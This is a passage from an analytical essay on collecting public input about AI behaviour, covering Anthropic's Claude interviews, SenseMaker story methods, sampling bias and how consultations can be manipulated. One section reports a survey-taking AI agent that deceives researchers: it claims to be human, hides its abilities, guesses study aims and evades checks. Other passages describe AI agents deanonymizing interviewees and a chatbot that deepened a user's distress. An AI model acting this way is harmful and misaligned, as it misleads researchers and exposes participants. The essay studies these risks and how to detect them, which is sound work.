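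The wording of the interview may have produced some of this overlap. After describing a hope, people had to say what would go against it, which invites them to name a related harm. People who talk at length are also more likely to mention both a benefit and a harm. Anthropic replies that the questions alone would have produced a similar overlap for every pair, whereas it ranged from 1.6 to 3 times what chance would produce. This variation shows that the overlap depends partly on the subject, but the questions could still have raised all the figures.

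Hybrid Horizons' *What do you want from AI?* notes that, in Anthropic's appendix, the average correlation between mentioning a benefit and mentioning its matching harm was 0.20 when people spoke from experience and 0.07 when they speculated. Both correlations are weak, but the difference fits Snowden's preference for asking about experience.

It is less clear that the conversation with Claude was necessary. In a comment on the same article, a reader who had run large surveys inside other products wrote that simple open questions also drew intensely personal answers. Anthropic could test this by giving a random half of its users a plain text box.

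### What one interview left to the end

One interviewee published the conversation in a blog post, *anthropic research subject #80,508*. The writer, who builds software, wanted AI to take over research and planning so that they could be "the conductor of the symphony". Their best experience with AI so far was using Claude to plan a new feature for an iPhone app, and they most feared AI that overrode its instructions. These answers fit easily into Anthropic's categories.

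The most useful account of how a chatbot should behave came after the main questions, when Claude asked if there was anything else. A couple of years earlier, the writer had been ill and under great stress at work, and started talking to a chatbot about it. At first this felt therapeutic, but then the chatbot focused on the writer's insecurities and encouraged the writer to keep exploring them, and the writer spent several days in a bad state. With a SenseMaker prompt about a time when AI had left someone relieved or worried, the interview would have asked for this story at the start.

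The interviewer also made such stories less likely, because its opening message asked people not to share anything private, including health details. This was a sensible precaution because the study would publish quotations, but anyone who followed it strictly would have left out an illness, or the question about a father's heart tablets. The published quotations about diagnoses and grief show that many people ignored the request, but nobody knows how many others followed it.

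Claude also interpreted the story as soon as it heard it, calling the episode frightening and describing it as "losing your sense of self", which the writer had not said. SenseMaker interviewers learn to avoid interpreting stories this way. Claude then helped to classify the answers, and the writer never had a chance to mark what the story was about or to see which category it was put in.

Anthropic went further in an economic analysis, using Claude to estimate how much more productive AI had made people, although the main interview questions had not asked about this. Inferring such answers from conversations can save researchers a lot of time, but a slider would have let each person give their own estimate.

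### The limits of asking only users

The large number of interviews does not make them representative, because everyone interviewed used Claude, saw the invitation and chose to accept it. Anthropic acknowledges that these people had already found enough value in AI to keep using it. Interviewing more people in the same way would reduce random error but not this bias.

The bias affects some findings more than others. The finding that 67% of interviewees viewed AI positively can't be applied to the public, because people who had tried Claude and disliked it had mostly left. The sample also excluded people who don't use AI but are affected by it, such as patients whose doctors rely on it. The complaints are more informative, because if 10.8% of satisfied customers still volunteer that AI is too agreeable, the problem is real enough to investigate, whatever non-users think.

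It is also uncertain whether the interviews changed Claude. Anthropic told participants that it would use the findings to build the model, and its privacy page allows it to use responses to improve its models and services. In the published results, however, Anthropic describes the interviews as reinforcing work already in progress and raising new questions, and names no change in Claude's behaviour. On its *Societal Impacts* page, it claims more generally that the team's findings lead to such changes.

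One result was a study of whether Claude improves people's lives over time, which Anthropic announced in March 2026. That study is probably Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), which appeared on 2 December and covers about 2,000 users. It found that people's wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude.

### Stories about things that have not happened

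Other researchers ask for invented stories. A design fiction is an imagined product or scene from a possible future, which gives people something concrete to react to. In scenario writing, participants write the story themselves or finish one that the researcher started.

A researcher might write: "It is 2031. Amina's father has told his AI assistant that he has stopped taking his heart tablets, and has asked it not to tell anyone. That evening Amina asks the assistant how he is." Participants write what happens next. Some might have the assistant tell Amina everything, while others might have it keep the secret or urge her father to talk to her himself. The researcher then compares the endings and looks at what goes wrong in them.

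Unlike memories, invented stories let people consider a situation before anyone has lived through it. A scenario would have let the participants in *Collective Constitutional AI* discuss whether an AI should report illegal activity, even though the model at the time could not report it. People can also write about a fictional father more freely than about their own.

But the endings aren't evidence that such things happen, or of what the writers would do. Snowden's objection to declared intentions applies even more to invented ones, and people may borrow their plots from films. The opening also strongly shapes the answers. Amina's story is about secrecy because the researcher wrote it that way, and a participant whose real worry is the cost of the tablets has little opportunity to say so.

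The other projects used imagination too. Anthropic's question about a magic wand asks people to write a short scenario, and the moral graph depends on GPT-4's stories about people who become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues warn that a convincing story could sway participants, and they suggest replacing these stories with real ones from participants' own conversations.

| Approach | Real or imagined events | Who interprets them | What is stored | Was a model changed? |
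|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story collection with self-signification | Real | The teller | The story and the teller's numbers | No AI project found |
| Moral graph | Real in some interviews, imagined in the comparisons | GPT-4 writes a card and the teller approves it | Conversations, cards and arrows | Not in the paper |
| Interviews with Claude users | Both | Claude, with researchers checking | Transcripts, categories and quotations | Anthropic names no specific change |
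| Design fictions and scenario writing | Imagined | Usually the researchers | The texts and the themes found in them | Not usually the aim |

Anthropic could try the missing combination with little new work. Its interviewer already works in 70 languages, so it could ask people for one recent experience with AI, good or bad, and then show them a few sliders and triads about it. Claude could classify the same stories separately, and Anthropic could check how often Claude's categories agree with what people say they meant.

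## Whose experience is heard, and whose is missed?

If Anthropic asked Claude users for stories and let them interpret those stories themselves, it would still miss people who don't use Claude. Coverage also depends on more than reaching the right people.

A collection covers people well if everyone the AI affects had a chance to take part. It covers experiences well if it contains the range of things that have happened to those people, including rare ones. It covers situations well if it contains the circumstances in which a model will have to choose a reply. A poll could include the right share of people who look after elderly parents but miss that one of them asked about heart tablets on a Saturday night. A story collection might include her account but lack other situations the model has to respond to, such as the same question from a 14-year-old, or from a man whose father has already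 swallowed both drugs.

| Method | People | Experiences | Situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll of a random sample | Strong | Weak, limited to what the questions list | Weak |
| Citizens' assembly | Balanced, but only a few dozen | Members can raise anything, but there are few of them | Weak, since proposals are general |
| Crowdsourced constitution | Depends on recruitment | Weak, since people write rules | A general rule applies widely but settles little |
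| Ranking of sample answers | Depends on recruitment | Weak | Good for the prompts that researchers chose |
| Story collection | Usually weak | Strong | Real and detailed, but only what tellers noticed |

Situations are the hardest to cover by asking the public. A user who got a wrong dose from a chatbot and never found out has no story to tell. There are also far more situations than people telling stories. If a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day, a one-in-a-million situation would come up about 100 times a day, but if 1,000 people each described one random conversation, there would be only a 0.1% chance that any of them described that situation. A developer can find more situations by sampling its own conversation records, where users' privacy allows. But a record usually ends when the user closes the chat, so it wouldn't show that the woman couldn't reach a doctor until Monday.

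### Why a percentage needs random selection

In a probability sample, researchers know each person's chance of selection. If every adult has a 1 in 50,000 chance, each person selected represents 50,000 adults, and the percentage of the sample who hold a view is an estimate of the percentage of the population who hold it. In an open call, people choose whether to take part, often for reasons connected with what they have to say.

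Suppose a share *p* of users have had a frightening exchange with a chatbot, and they are *k* times as likely as other users to answer a call for stories. Their share among the tellers will be:

Observed share = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

If 10% of users were frightened and they are three times as likely as other users to respond, they will make up 25% of storytellers. If they would rather forget the episode and are only a third as likely to respond, they will make up less than 4%. The organisers don't know this ratio, *k*, and can't learn it by collecting more stories.

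Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) shows how much recruitment matters in ordinary surveys. Pew compared three panels recruited at random with three opt-in samples, whose members had mostly responded to advertisements or signed up for rewards. Pew checked all six against 28 facts known from government data and similar sources. After weighting, the random panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8. The opt-in samples overestimated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points.

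Random selection doesn't solve everything, because researchers know how likely they are to invite someone but not how likely that person is to agree. All three random panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points. *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* (Enns and Marshall, 2026) argues that random selection is no longer a reliable sign of accuracy. Enns and Marshall work for a survey company that uses both random and non-random samples, so they have an interest in the answer, but the turnout figures support some of their case. An open call for stories is weaker here than either kind of survey, because it usually has no targets for whom to include.

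Stories can, however, be collected from a random sample. Guijt and colleagues warn that researchers can't generalise from a sample chosen any other way. The Ecuadorian evaluation in their guide selected refugees at random from lists of the programme's participants, aiming for 480 people and a 5-point margin of error. Triple-S could not have done this because it had no sampling frame. An AI company could sample its users this way because it has a list of them, but it has no such list of everyone else.

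### What weighting can and cannot repair

Researchers use weighting to correct a sample that doesn't match the population. If people over 65 are 20% of adults but only 5% of the sample, each one in the sample counts four times. The usual method, raking, adjusts for age, sex, education and other traits one at a time, and repeats these adjustments until the sample matches the population on every trait.

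Weighting works only if the people over 65 who answered resemble those who didn't, and in an online collection about AI they probably won't. The Korean blog post *AI 챗봇 안 쓰는 미국 성인 51%, 거절인가 밀려남인가* (Lee, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 77% of Americans aged 65 and over did not use chatbots. The few older people who volunteered stories about AI would mostly be users, and weighting would make them represent people who avoid it.

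*For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) tested several weighting methods on more than 30,000 opt-in interviews. The average bias was 8.4 points before weighting, and even the best method removed only about 30% of it. With raking, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 cut the estimated margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the bias stayed at 6.3 points.

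The choice of weighting characteristics mattered more than the statistical technique. When Mercer and colleagues weighted by party and other political characteristics as well as demographics, the bias on questions about political engagement fell from 22.3 points to 10.6. For a study of AI, the equivalent characteristic would probably be how often people use it. But weighting can't help if a group is missing entirely, as non-users were from Anthropic's 80,508 interviews. It also doesn't produce more stories, so if one teller counts as four people, researchers still have only one account to read.

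### The chance of finding a rare experience

Suppose 0.5% of people have seen a chatbot persuade a relative to stop taking a medicine. The chance that a random group of *n* people includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)^n

However, each person in a story collection usually tells only one story, and people who have had the experience may choose to write about something else. The last column assumes that only one in five of them would tell it.

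| People chosen at random | At least one has had the experience | At least one tells it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18% | 4% |
| 200 | 63% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 63% |

A large collection is therefore much more likely than an assembly of 40 people to include someone with the experience. But assembly members talk for days and may each mention several experiences, which reduces this advantage. If they mentioned every relevant experience, the assembly would have an 18% chance of hearing about this one, the same as a collection of 200 stories.

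These figures assume random selection, which open calls don't use. A call posted in a patients' group might reach someone with the experience on the first day, while one posted on a site for programmers might never reach anyone who has it. Assembly members aren't a purely random sample either, because they have agreed to give up several days.

Even with random selection, one story gives little information about how common the experience is. If 200 random people told exactly one such story, and everyone with the experience had reported it, the 95% confidence interval for the share of people with that experience would run from about one in 8,000 to one in 36. The story would be a good reason to investigate, but a developer couldn't use it to estimate how many users were in danger.

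A poll can estimate that number once somebody knows what to ask, but opt-in polls are unreliable for rare experiences and views. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) describes "bogus responding", in which people answer "yes" whatever the question. If 3% of respondents did this, an experience shared by 0.5% of people would appear to affect about 3.5%. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked* recounts how a 2023 YouGov poll for The Economist found a striking amount of Holocaust denial among young Americans, whereas Pew found very little in a random sample. YouGov also ran Anthropic's poll and builds its samples from an opt-in panel, so small percentages in that poll deserve particular caution.

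### Who does not tell a story

Many people are still not heard in SenseMaker projects, although the Cynefin Centre's Doyle and Smith (2021) promise in *Engage. Empower. Enact* that SenseMaker gets around barriers of literacy and language and "makes sure everyone's voice is heard".

*Self-interpreted narrative capture* (Lee and Bartels, 2019) describes a 2017 project that collected stories about the lives of Amerasians, the children of American soldiers and Vietnamese women. In the United States, people could take part through an interview or a web link shared by Amerasian organisations. Only 10 of the link's 162 visitors completed the questions. Some people distrusted the project because a Vietnamese university was involved, and others found it too painful to remember or were uncomfortable writing in English. In Vietnam, where interviewers met people face to face, 231 people told 319 stories,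 and some travelled a long way to do so.

Fear of exposure can be reasonable. The Vietnamese authorities tried to find out who had taken part, and failed because the researchers had recorded no names. *Making Sense of Complexity* warns that readers may be able to work out where an anonymous story came from. People with the most revealing stories about AI, such as an employee who pasted confidential files into a chatbot, may have similar reasons to keep quiet.

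Lack of time excludes others. *When It's a Girl* (Bartels, King and Lee, 2021) examines stories about the lives of women and girls near United Nations bases in Haiti. Interviewers approached people at bus stops, shops and markets, and about 72% of those whose stories the researchers analysed were men. Bartels and colleagues suggest that women had less time, spent less of it in public places and feared being judged. *Perspectives of people in Mali toward genetically-modified mosquitoes for malaria control*, a survey, also reports that women were harder to interview because they were cooking, fetching water and looking after babies.

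People also need an internet connection to contribute stories online. *Visualising the voices of nursing*, which used SenseMaker with nurses in Northern Ireland, acknowledges that it could reach only people with a suitable device and Wi-Fi. The United Nations agency for digital technologies estimates that 2 billion people worldwide are offline (ITU, 2026). In low-income countries, only 32% of people use the internet and 57% of those aged 10 and over own a mobile phone.

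These gaps can make the results too positive. *I don't know if we'll ever live in harmony*, a study of Syrian girls in Lebanon, points out that girls who couldn't take part may have been even more isolated than those who did. If so, the stories understate the problems.

### What it costs to reach them

Researchers can reach many of these people by sending interviewers to record spoken stories. In Lebanon, Bakhache and colleagues gave each of their twelve interviewers four days of training and an iPad. If a teller disliked being recorded, the interviewer listened and then recorded the story in their own voice. Interviews took 25 to 30 minutes, so the 1,422 stories required roughly 600 to 700 hours of interviewing, not counting travel and supervision. Human interviewers would have needed about 40,000 hours to conduct Anthropic's interviews at half an hour each.

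An AI interviewer that talks could remove much of this burden and help people who can't read. It wouldn't help people without an internet connection, and people who distrust AI are unlikely to explain their distrust to one.

Human interviewers can't remove every barrier either. Many of the Amerasians in Vietnam had little schooling and found triads hard to understand. Interviewers had to explain the triads, sometimes repeatedly, which gave them more influence over the answers than the method is meant to allow. Some people told their whole life story, so it was unclear which event their dots described.

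Local interviewers can win trust that outsiders can't, and Doyle and Smith suggest that young people could collect stories from their grandparents. But people may hide things from a neighbour or a grandchild that they would tell a stranger. Local organisations also tend to reach mostly their own members. Lee and Bartels recruited through one Amerasian association and met few people outside it, so they don't know whether Amerasians without its support would have told different stories. Recruiting through several organisations would reduce this problem but take more work.

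Quotas ensure that a collection includes enough people from each group. Bakhache and colleagues aimed for at least 300 stories in each of three places, to get at least 50 from each group they wanted to compare. Quotas don't make the selection random, because an interviewer who needs 50 fathers can still choose the 50 who are easiest to find. Quotas also distort the totals, as when the Lebanese project sought out married girls.

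Doyle and Smith propose choosing the members of a citizens' assembly by lottery from people who have told stories, which would be faster than sending letters. They describe the resulting assembly as representative and randomly selected, but the lottery can't select anyone who never told a story, so the assembly would have every gap described above.

### People who never use AI

About half of American adults never use AI chatbots, according to *Pew finds privacy and accuracy concerns keep many adults off AI chatbots* (2026), and 60% of them gave lack of interest as a major reason. Lee distinguishes people who have rejected AI from those who don't know how to use it. In a South Korean survey, about a quarter of non-users in their sixties said they did not know how to use AI.

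A study of AI users mainly misses the experiences of non-users, such as a job applicant whom an automated system rejected, or a man whose wife asks a chatbot about their marriage. It can still include AI's critics. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that young adults are much more likely than older people to use chatbots, but are also the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves.

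*Collective Constitutional AI* assumed that screening out people unfamiliar with generative AI would not bias its sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But that figure suggests the screening could have excluded about four in ten adults. The sample also couldn't be balanced by race, because the company that supplied the participants didn't track it.

A story collection can include non-users if its prompt doesn't require them to have used AI. The prompt might ask, "Think of a time when a computer system, or someone relying on one, affected you or a person you know. What happened?" Some people will still have nothing to tell because they don't know that AI was involved. Others may not think the subject applies to them. For example, Lee and Bartels got no responses from Amerasians whom the United States had evacuated as small children. They think many of these people didn't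 see themselves as a separate group.

People may also feel unable to judge something unfamiliar. As one man in the Malian survey put it, "If you don't know something, you can't say whether it's important or not". A citizens' assembly can address this by inviting people whether or not they use AI and teaching them about it before asking what they want. Davies, in *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, sets out ways to do this internationally, including a global assembly and a series of local discussions in different countries. But an assembly takes far more time than telling a story. In Switzerland, only about one in 40 people invited were willing and able to give four days, and those who couldn't may include many of the busy people whom story collectors also miss.

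## How easily could each method be manipulated?

People can manipulate an open online consultation by submitting fake comments. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, and received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A college student had used software to submit 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality under invented names. A campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted about 8.5 million comments opposing net neutrality rules in the names of real people without their consent.

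### Three kinds of manipulator

Outsiders can submit false contributions, as the student did. Organised groups can also mobilise real people and tell them what to say. This is ordinary campaigning, but it misleads a developer who treats the results as representative of the public. The sponsor, which for AI is usually the developer, can frame the exercise to get the answer it wants.

| Method | Outsiders with false entries | Organised groups of real people | The sponsor |
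|---|---|---|---|
| Poll of a random sample | Hard, since nobody can volunteer | Hard | Chooses the questions and answer options |
| Citizens' assembly | Very hard, since members attend in person | Possible if supporters accept invitations more often | Chooses the topic and the experts |
| Crowdsourced constitution | Easy if anyone can join | Easy if anyone can join | Chooses the opening statements and the cut-off |
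| Ranking of sample answers | Depends on recruitment | Depends on recruitment | Chooses the prompts and the answers |
| Story collection | Easy through an open link | Easy through an open link | Chooses the prompt, the labels and which stories to publicise |

An organised group can get a larger share of an assembly's seats than its share of the population, because few other people accept an invitation (about one in 40 in Switzerland). Suppose 1% of residents belonged to a movement and half of the members invited agreed to come. They would make up about 17% of the volunteers and could expect about seven of the 40 seats. Weighting by age, sex, education and politics would reduce this only if the movement's members were unusual in those respects.

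*Collective Constitutional AI* recruited its participants, so outsiders couldn't join simply by following a link. But to protect minorities, it scored each statement by multiplying its support in two groups of voters, so a few infiltrators who imitated the smaller group could have blocked a statement. The 38,252 votes on 275 statements average about 139 per statement, of which about 49 would have come from the smaller group. Suppose 20 infiltrators voted like that group on everything else but opposed one statement that 90% of its genuine members supported. Support in the group would fall to about 64%. Even if everyone in the larger group supported the statement, its score would be about 0.64, below the cut-off of 0.723.

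An even smaller attack could manipulate the full scoring guides in *CoVal*, because a criterion that only one person rated can carry a lot of weight.

A sponsor can skew a poll without false participants by choosing how many answer options to offer. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning, asked a group of mostly conservative Americans whether the country spends too little on defence. In one version of the question 61% said it did, compared with 30% in another version that differed only in the number of answer options. Story collections are open to the same abuse, and the *SenseMaker* wiki page warns of designs that reflect "a desire to manipulate those providing responses".

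### Do triads prevent gaming?

Snowden's main protection against manipulation is the triad. The Cynefin Co's *Describe don't evaluate* explains that balanced labels keep respondents from "having any inkling as to the desired result". Insight Platforms' *What is Active Sensemaking?* goes further and claims there is "no way to 'game' the instrument" because there are no right or wrong answers.

This argument is reasonable for people who want to please the researcher, because someone choosing between "doing what I asked", "telling me the truth" and "protecting someone who could be hurt" can't easily guess which answer an AI company would like.

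Triads may reduce the number of individuals who flatter the company, but they do very little against coordination, because a campaign group already knows what answer it wants. Suppose a group thinks chatbots give too many warnings. It can ask its supporters to write about a warning that annoyed them and to place the dot near "doing what I asked". Ambiguous labels might lead some supporters to put the dot elsewhere, but the group could send them a picture of the triangle with the right spot marked.

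### Participants written by machines

A group that wants to skew the results no longer needs many supporters, because software can pose as them. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent built to complete online surveys. A prompt of about 500 words gives the agent an invented person's age, education, income and other traits. The agent keeps a record of its earlier answers and types one key at a time, with plausible typos.

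The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. When asked to type 17 if it was human or the first digits of pi if it was a language model, it typed 17 every time. It also refused nearly all tasks that would have revealed unusual abilities, such as writing code in the old programming language FORTRAN.

Westwood could control the agent's answers with one extra sentence. The agent normally named China as America's main military rival in 86% of trials, but this fell to 12% when it was told never to answer in a way that was negative towards China. It could also usually guess a study's purpose. In a replication of a well-known experiment on attitudes to war, it did so in 85% of trials with one version and 96% with the other. Hiding the hypothesis may therefore work less well against software than Snowden hopes it does against people.

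However, passing a survey's checks is easier than getting into the survey repeatedly. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that recruitment companies such as Prolific track each account over time and look for suspicious patterns across studies. Westwood did not test whether an agent could get past this monitoring. One of the reply's five co-authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's study also rejected the reply. The distinction is still a good one, and later evidence suggests that the better platforms keep most agents out.

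Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave a survey with 12 detection tests to AI agents, respondents on seven platforms, and 211 people they met in person. The five tests that worked well looked for unnatural typing, superhuman knowledge, signs of automated browsing, and obedience to instructions in transparent text that only software would read. Only 2.4% of the people seen in person failed any of these five tests. On the platforms, the rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that uses Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

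These tests caught all six agents that outside experts had built without seeing the survey, but never caught an agent whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them. That agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody would use it to earn money. But the loss would hardly deter someone who wanted to change how a popular chatbot behaves, since 20 false entries would cost about $125.

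People also use AI to help with their own answers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) suspected AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, both collected in the summer of 2025. They suspected none among Prolific participants whom they had asked not to use AI. Such a request is easy to add, so any story project should include one, but it won't stop a manipulator. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but made the data worse.

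These studies mostly concern people seeking payment. None documents a group using AI to steer a public consultation, so they show that such an attack is possible but not how often it happens.

### Can anyone recognise a false story?

Early machine-written stories were easy to notice. Stuff (2024) reports that researchers who collected 60 stories in late 2023 found many of them stilted and full of moral advice, and concluded that participants or bots had used AI to write them.

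Newer AI-written accounts are much harder to spot. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, mixed 50 real interviews from Anthropic's first trial with 50 that a model had invented, and asked 30 people to tell them apart. They were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing. They judged the real interviews to be real 69% of the time and the invented ones 70% of the time. The interviews were about using AI at work, so people might do better with accounts of grief or fear.

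Detection software also often misses AI-written responses. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, had AI agents imitate particular people throughout a survey, and existing detectors did little better than chance. Analysing all of a respondent's answers together worked better, because the agents skipped fewer optional questions than humans did and wrote answers of more similar length. But when set to wrongly flag 5% of humans, this method caught only 28% of the AI submissions. It also needs several written answers from each person, whereas a SenseMaker form usually collects one story and a title.

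Even a perfect detector of AI text would not identify false stories, because a campaigner can type an invented story by hand, and a person who finds writing difficult might tell a true story using a tool like the one Skeggs and colleagues built. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) also cites evidence that detectors do worse on human writing that AI has revised.

### Twenty false entries among a thousand

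Suppose 980 people answer a poll honestly and a manipulator adds 20 false answers, all of them "yes". If the honest share of "yes" answers is *p*, the published share will be:

0.98p + 0.02

The increase is 0.02 × (1 − p), where p is the share of honest respondents who said yes, so it is at most two percentage points. If half of them said yes, the result rises by one point, well within the usual margin of error of about three points for 1,000 people.

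Such a small change matters only when the result is close. Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential election, with an average of 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 false respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead. Few polls about chatbots have a winner, and a developer would probably treat 64% and 65% as the same finding.

Suppose 980 people tell stories about AI and mark them on the triad, and nobody places a dot near "protecting someone who could be hurt". The manipulator then adds 20 false stories there. If the average weight for that corner was 20, it rises only to 21.6 at most. But on the chart, the false stories form a cluster in a corner that would otherwise be empty.

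Analysts using this method look for such clusters. The guide by Guijt and colleagues, published by the aid organisation CRS, includes a triad "highlighting a minor story cluster". The analysts would probably read all 20 false stories, but perhaps only a sample of the 980 real ones.

They can't solve this by ignoring small clusters, because finding rare experiences is one of the main reasons to collect stories. Polls have a similar weakness when analysts look at small groups. If a poll has 50 genuine respondents aged over 80 and the 20 false respondents all claim to be that old, the false ones will make up 29% of the group.

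A clumsy attack might be noticed, for example if 20 dots arrived in the same place within an hour, but a careful group would spread its dots out. Dots at the extremes are not suspicious in themselves, since many people interviewed in Lebanon placed theirs there.

A better protection is to collect stories again from people the manipulator can't choose. A developer could give the same prompt to 200 randomly selected users. If 2% of all users would tell such a story, there is about a 1.8% chance that none of the 200 would. If none did, that would suggest that the original stories were false, or that the experience is much rarer than the first collection implied. Snowden's advice to start with small experiments also helps, because a false cluster would then lead to a limited trial rather than a new rule for every user.

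### Why removing names is not enough

Checking people's identities is the obvious way to keep out false storytellers, but people may tell more revealing stories if nobody can trace them. Researchers collecting Amerasians' stories in Vietnam didn't need names because interviewers had met the storytellers. If an online collection kept no information about its storytellers, its organizers couldn't tell whether one person had sent 20 stories.

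Removing names from interviews protects people much less than it used to. Anthropic published the 1,250 interviews from its first trial with some identifying details removed. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found that 24 of the 125 scientists interviewed had mentioned published work, and used AI models with web search to identify that work in six cases. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. The interviewer had asked scientists to describe a recent project, and its follow-up questions sometimes drew out the details that made them identifiable.

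Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify 33 of the scientists and judged that their agent had named nine correctly and two wrongly. Wen and Li tried all 1,250 interviews and found 43 where repeated searches for the interviewee led to the same person. Neither team had a list of the real names, so some matches may be wrong. A wrong match can also do harm, because it attributes the interview to someone who never gave it.

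Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it considered the removal of details "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But its interviewer had assured people in the general workforce group that what they shared would not be "personally attributed" to them, so they could reasonably have expected to stay anonymous.

Removing more details gives only limited protection. Wen and Li tested this on invented interviews based on real people whose identities they knew. They took a sample of interviews in which at least one of their 12 AI configurations had already identified the person. After software masked the names of people, places and organisations, at least one configuration still identified the person in 85% of the sample. Replacing personal details with false ones cut the average success rate from 75% to 34%, but doing this to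 a collection of real experiences would damage the evidence.

Micro-narratives are probably harder for strangers to trace than these interviews. Strangers can often match a scientist's project to a published paper, but there is no such paper for the woman's question about her father's heart tablets. Wen and Li's configurations also identified professors far more often than actors. But the woman's brother might recognise her story immediately, especially if her age and town were given with it.

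Outsiders can't tell whether the sponsoring company has summarised the stories fairly unless they can read them, but publishing them could expose the people who told them. The company could instead let a few independent researchers read the full collection under a confidentiality agreement.

### Checking that tellers are real

Quinn, Richards and colleagues (2026) report in *Navigating the Rise of Artificial Intelligence and Imposter Participants* that their British interview study of serious illness and financial insecurity received hundreds of false applications written with AI. To verify identities, they checked postcodes, confirmed British telephone numbers and held short introductory calls. This filtered out suspected impostors without excluding people who had little access to technology, but it took a lot of staff time.

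Organisers can check people's identities without attaching names to their stories. One organisation could check each person and approve a single-use code for them, and another could collect a story with each code. With a technique called a blind signature, the first organisation can approve a code without seeing it, so the two can't use the codes to match names to stories even if they cooperate. This would prevent one person from sending 20 stories, but 20 real people could still agree on what to say, and a story's contents could still reveal who told it.

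Inviting a random sample also makes coordination harder, because a group can't choose which of its members are invited. Westwood thinks polls that select people by postal address are probably immune to AI agents. An AI company could invite a random sample of accounts that existed before it announced the project. Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account, so an organised group of users could have taken part together. But random invitations, unlike an open call, can't target people likely to have had a rare experience. An invited person can also still ask a chatbot to invent a story.

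Follow-up contact can test the story itself. In Data & Society's *Chatbots in Disguise*, researchers interviewed people who said they used chatbots for their mental health. Their answers were plausible but vague. After nearly 25 minutes of careful questions, one man admitted that he hardly used chatbots for this. He explained that people like him have ChatGPT play the kind of participant a study wants, then rehearse its answers or read them out.

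Calling all 1,000 tellers would be expensive, but a developer could call only those whose stories might change a decision, such as the 20 in the new cluster. It would need to ask for contact details when it collected the stories, store those details apart from the stories and delete them after the calls. But discarding every unverified story would remove some true ones, since people whose stories could get them into trouble may refuse to give a phone number.

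## Who decides what a story means?

A phone call can confirm that the woman with the question about heart tablets exists and that her story is true, but someone must still decide what the story is about. A developer may change how the model answers if a researcher files the story under overcautious chatbots, but may do nothing if the researcher files it under access to doctors.

Self-signification lets the teller decide what a story means. *Making Sense of Complexity* credits the method with reducing researcher bias, and *The association between perceived psychosocial support and resilience among Venezuelan migrant women* goes further, calling it "robust against interpretation" bias. The method does reduce researcher bias, but the stronger claim is wrong because tellers make only one of the decisions that determine what a collection means.

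### What the organiser still decides

The organiser first chooses the prompt. For *Associations between child marriage and food insecurity in Zimbabwe*, interviewers asked for a story about what it is like for young people in the community to get married. That suited the study, but because the prompt named the subject, the stories could not show whether people would have raised it themselves, as people in Lebanon did.

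The organiser then writes the signifiers. In *Whose voice?* (The Cynefin Company, 2013), Snowden explains that the researcher's theory is "represented as triads". The theory is therefore in the questions before anyone tells a story, whereas in an ordinary interview study researchers apply it to the transcripts. An evaluator writing for The Cynefin Company describes a team that derived its triads from the goals of the process it was assessing. Such triads can show whether people experienced what the organisers hoped they would, but they are less likely to reveal unintended effects. Some of the evaluator's colleagues still doubted that the exercise was valid, even after the team had rehearsed the analysis with invented data.

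Labels also limit what people can record with a dot. In safety projects, The Cynefin Company has used a triad with corners for pressure from co-workers, from supervisors or managers, and from the tellers themselves. None of these fits a nurse who felt pressure from a patient's family. If she places a dot anyway, the software stores three numbers like everyone else's, with no sign that the labels didn't fit. The woman with the heart tablets would have similar trouble if the corners were obedience, honesty and protection, but she cared most about getting an answer before Monday.

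Snowden accepts that labels impose a structure. In The Cynefin Company's *the new luddites*, he calls them a "grammar of meaning" that lets tellers and researchers communicate, and argues that tellers can at least see the labels, whereas a researcher's own framework stays hidden. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which repeats text classification from political science, supports his point about hidden frameworks. It reports that most of the original studies never published their codebooks, the written rules that coders follow. Anyone who sees a triad can object to its labels, but tellers can't replace them.

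Organisers also choose which dots deserve attention. Snowden writes that he tends to ignore the ambiguous dots in the centre of a triangle because outliers interest him more. In a study of AI, organisers who did the same could discard some of the most useful stories. If a dot is in the centre because obedience, honesty and protection all mattered a great deal, the assistant may have faced a real conflict between them, and developers most need to know what people want in such cases.

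Finally, someone picks the stories to read and quote. In a post for The Cynefin Company, Snowden recommends looking only at stories that help explain a statistical pattern. This limits cherry-picking, but the patterns depend on the labels, so the labels influence which stories anyone reads.

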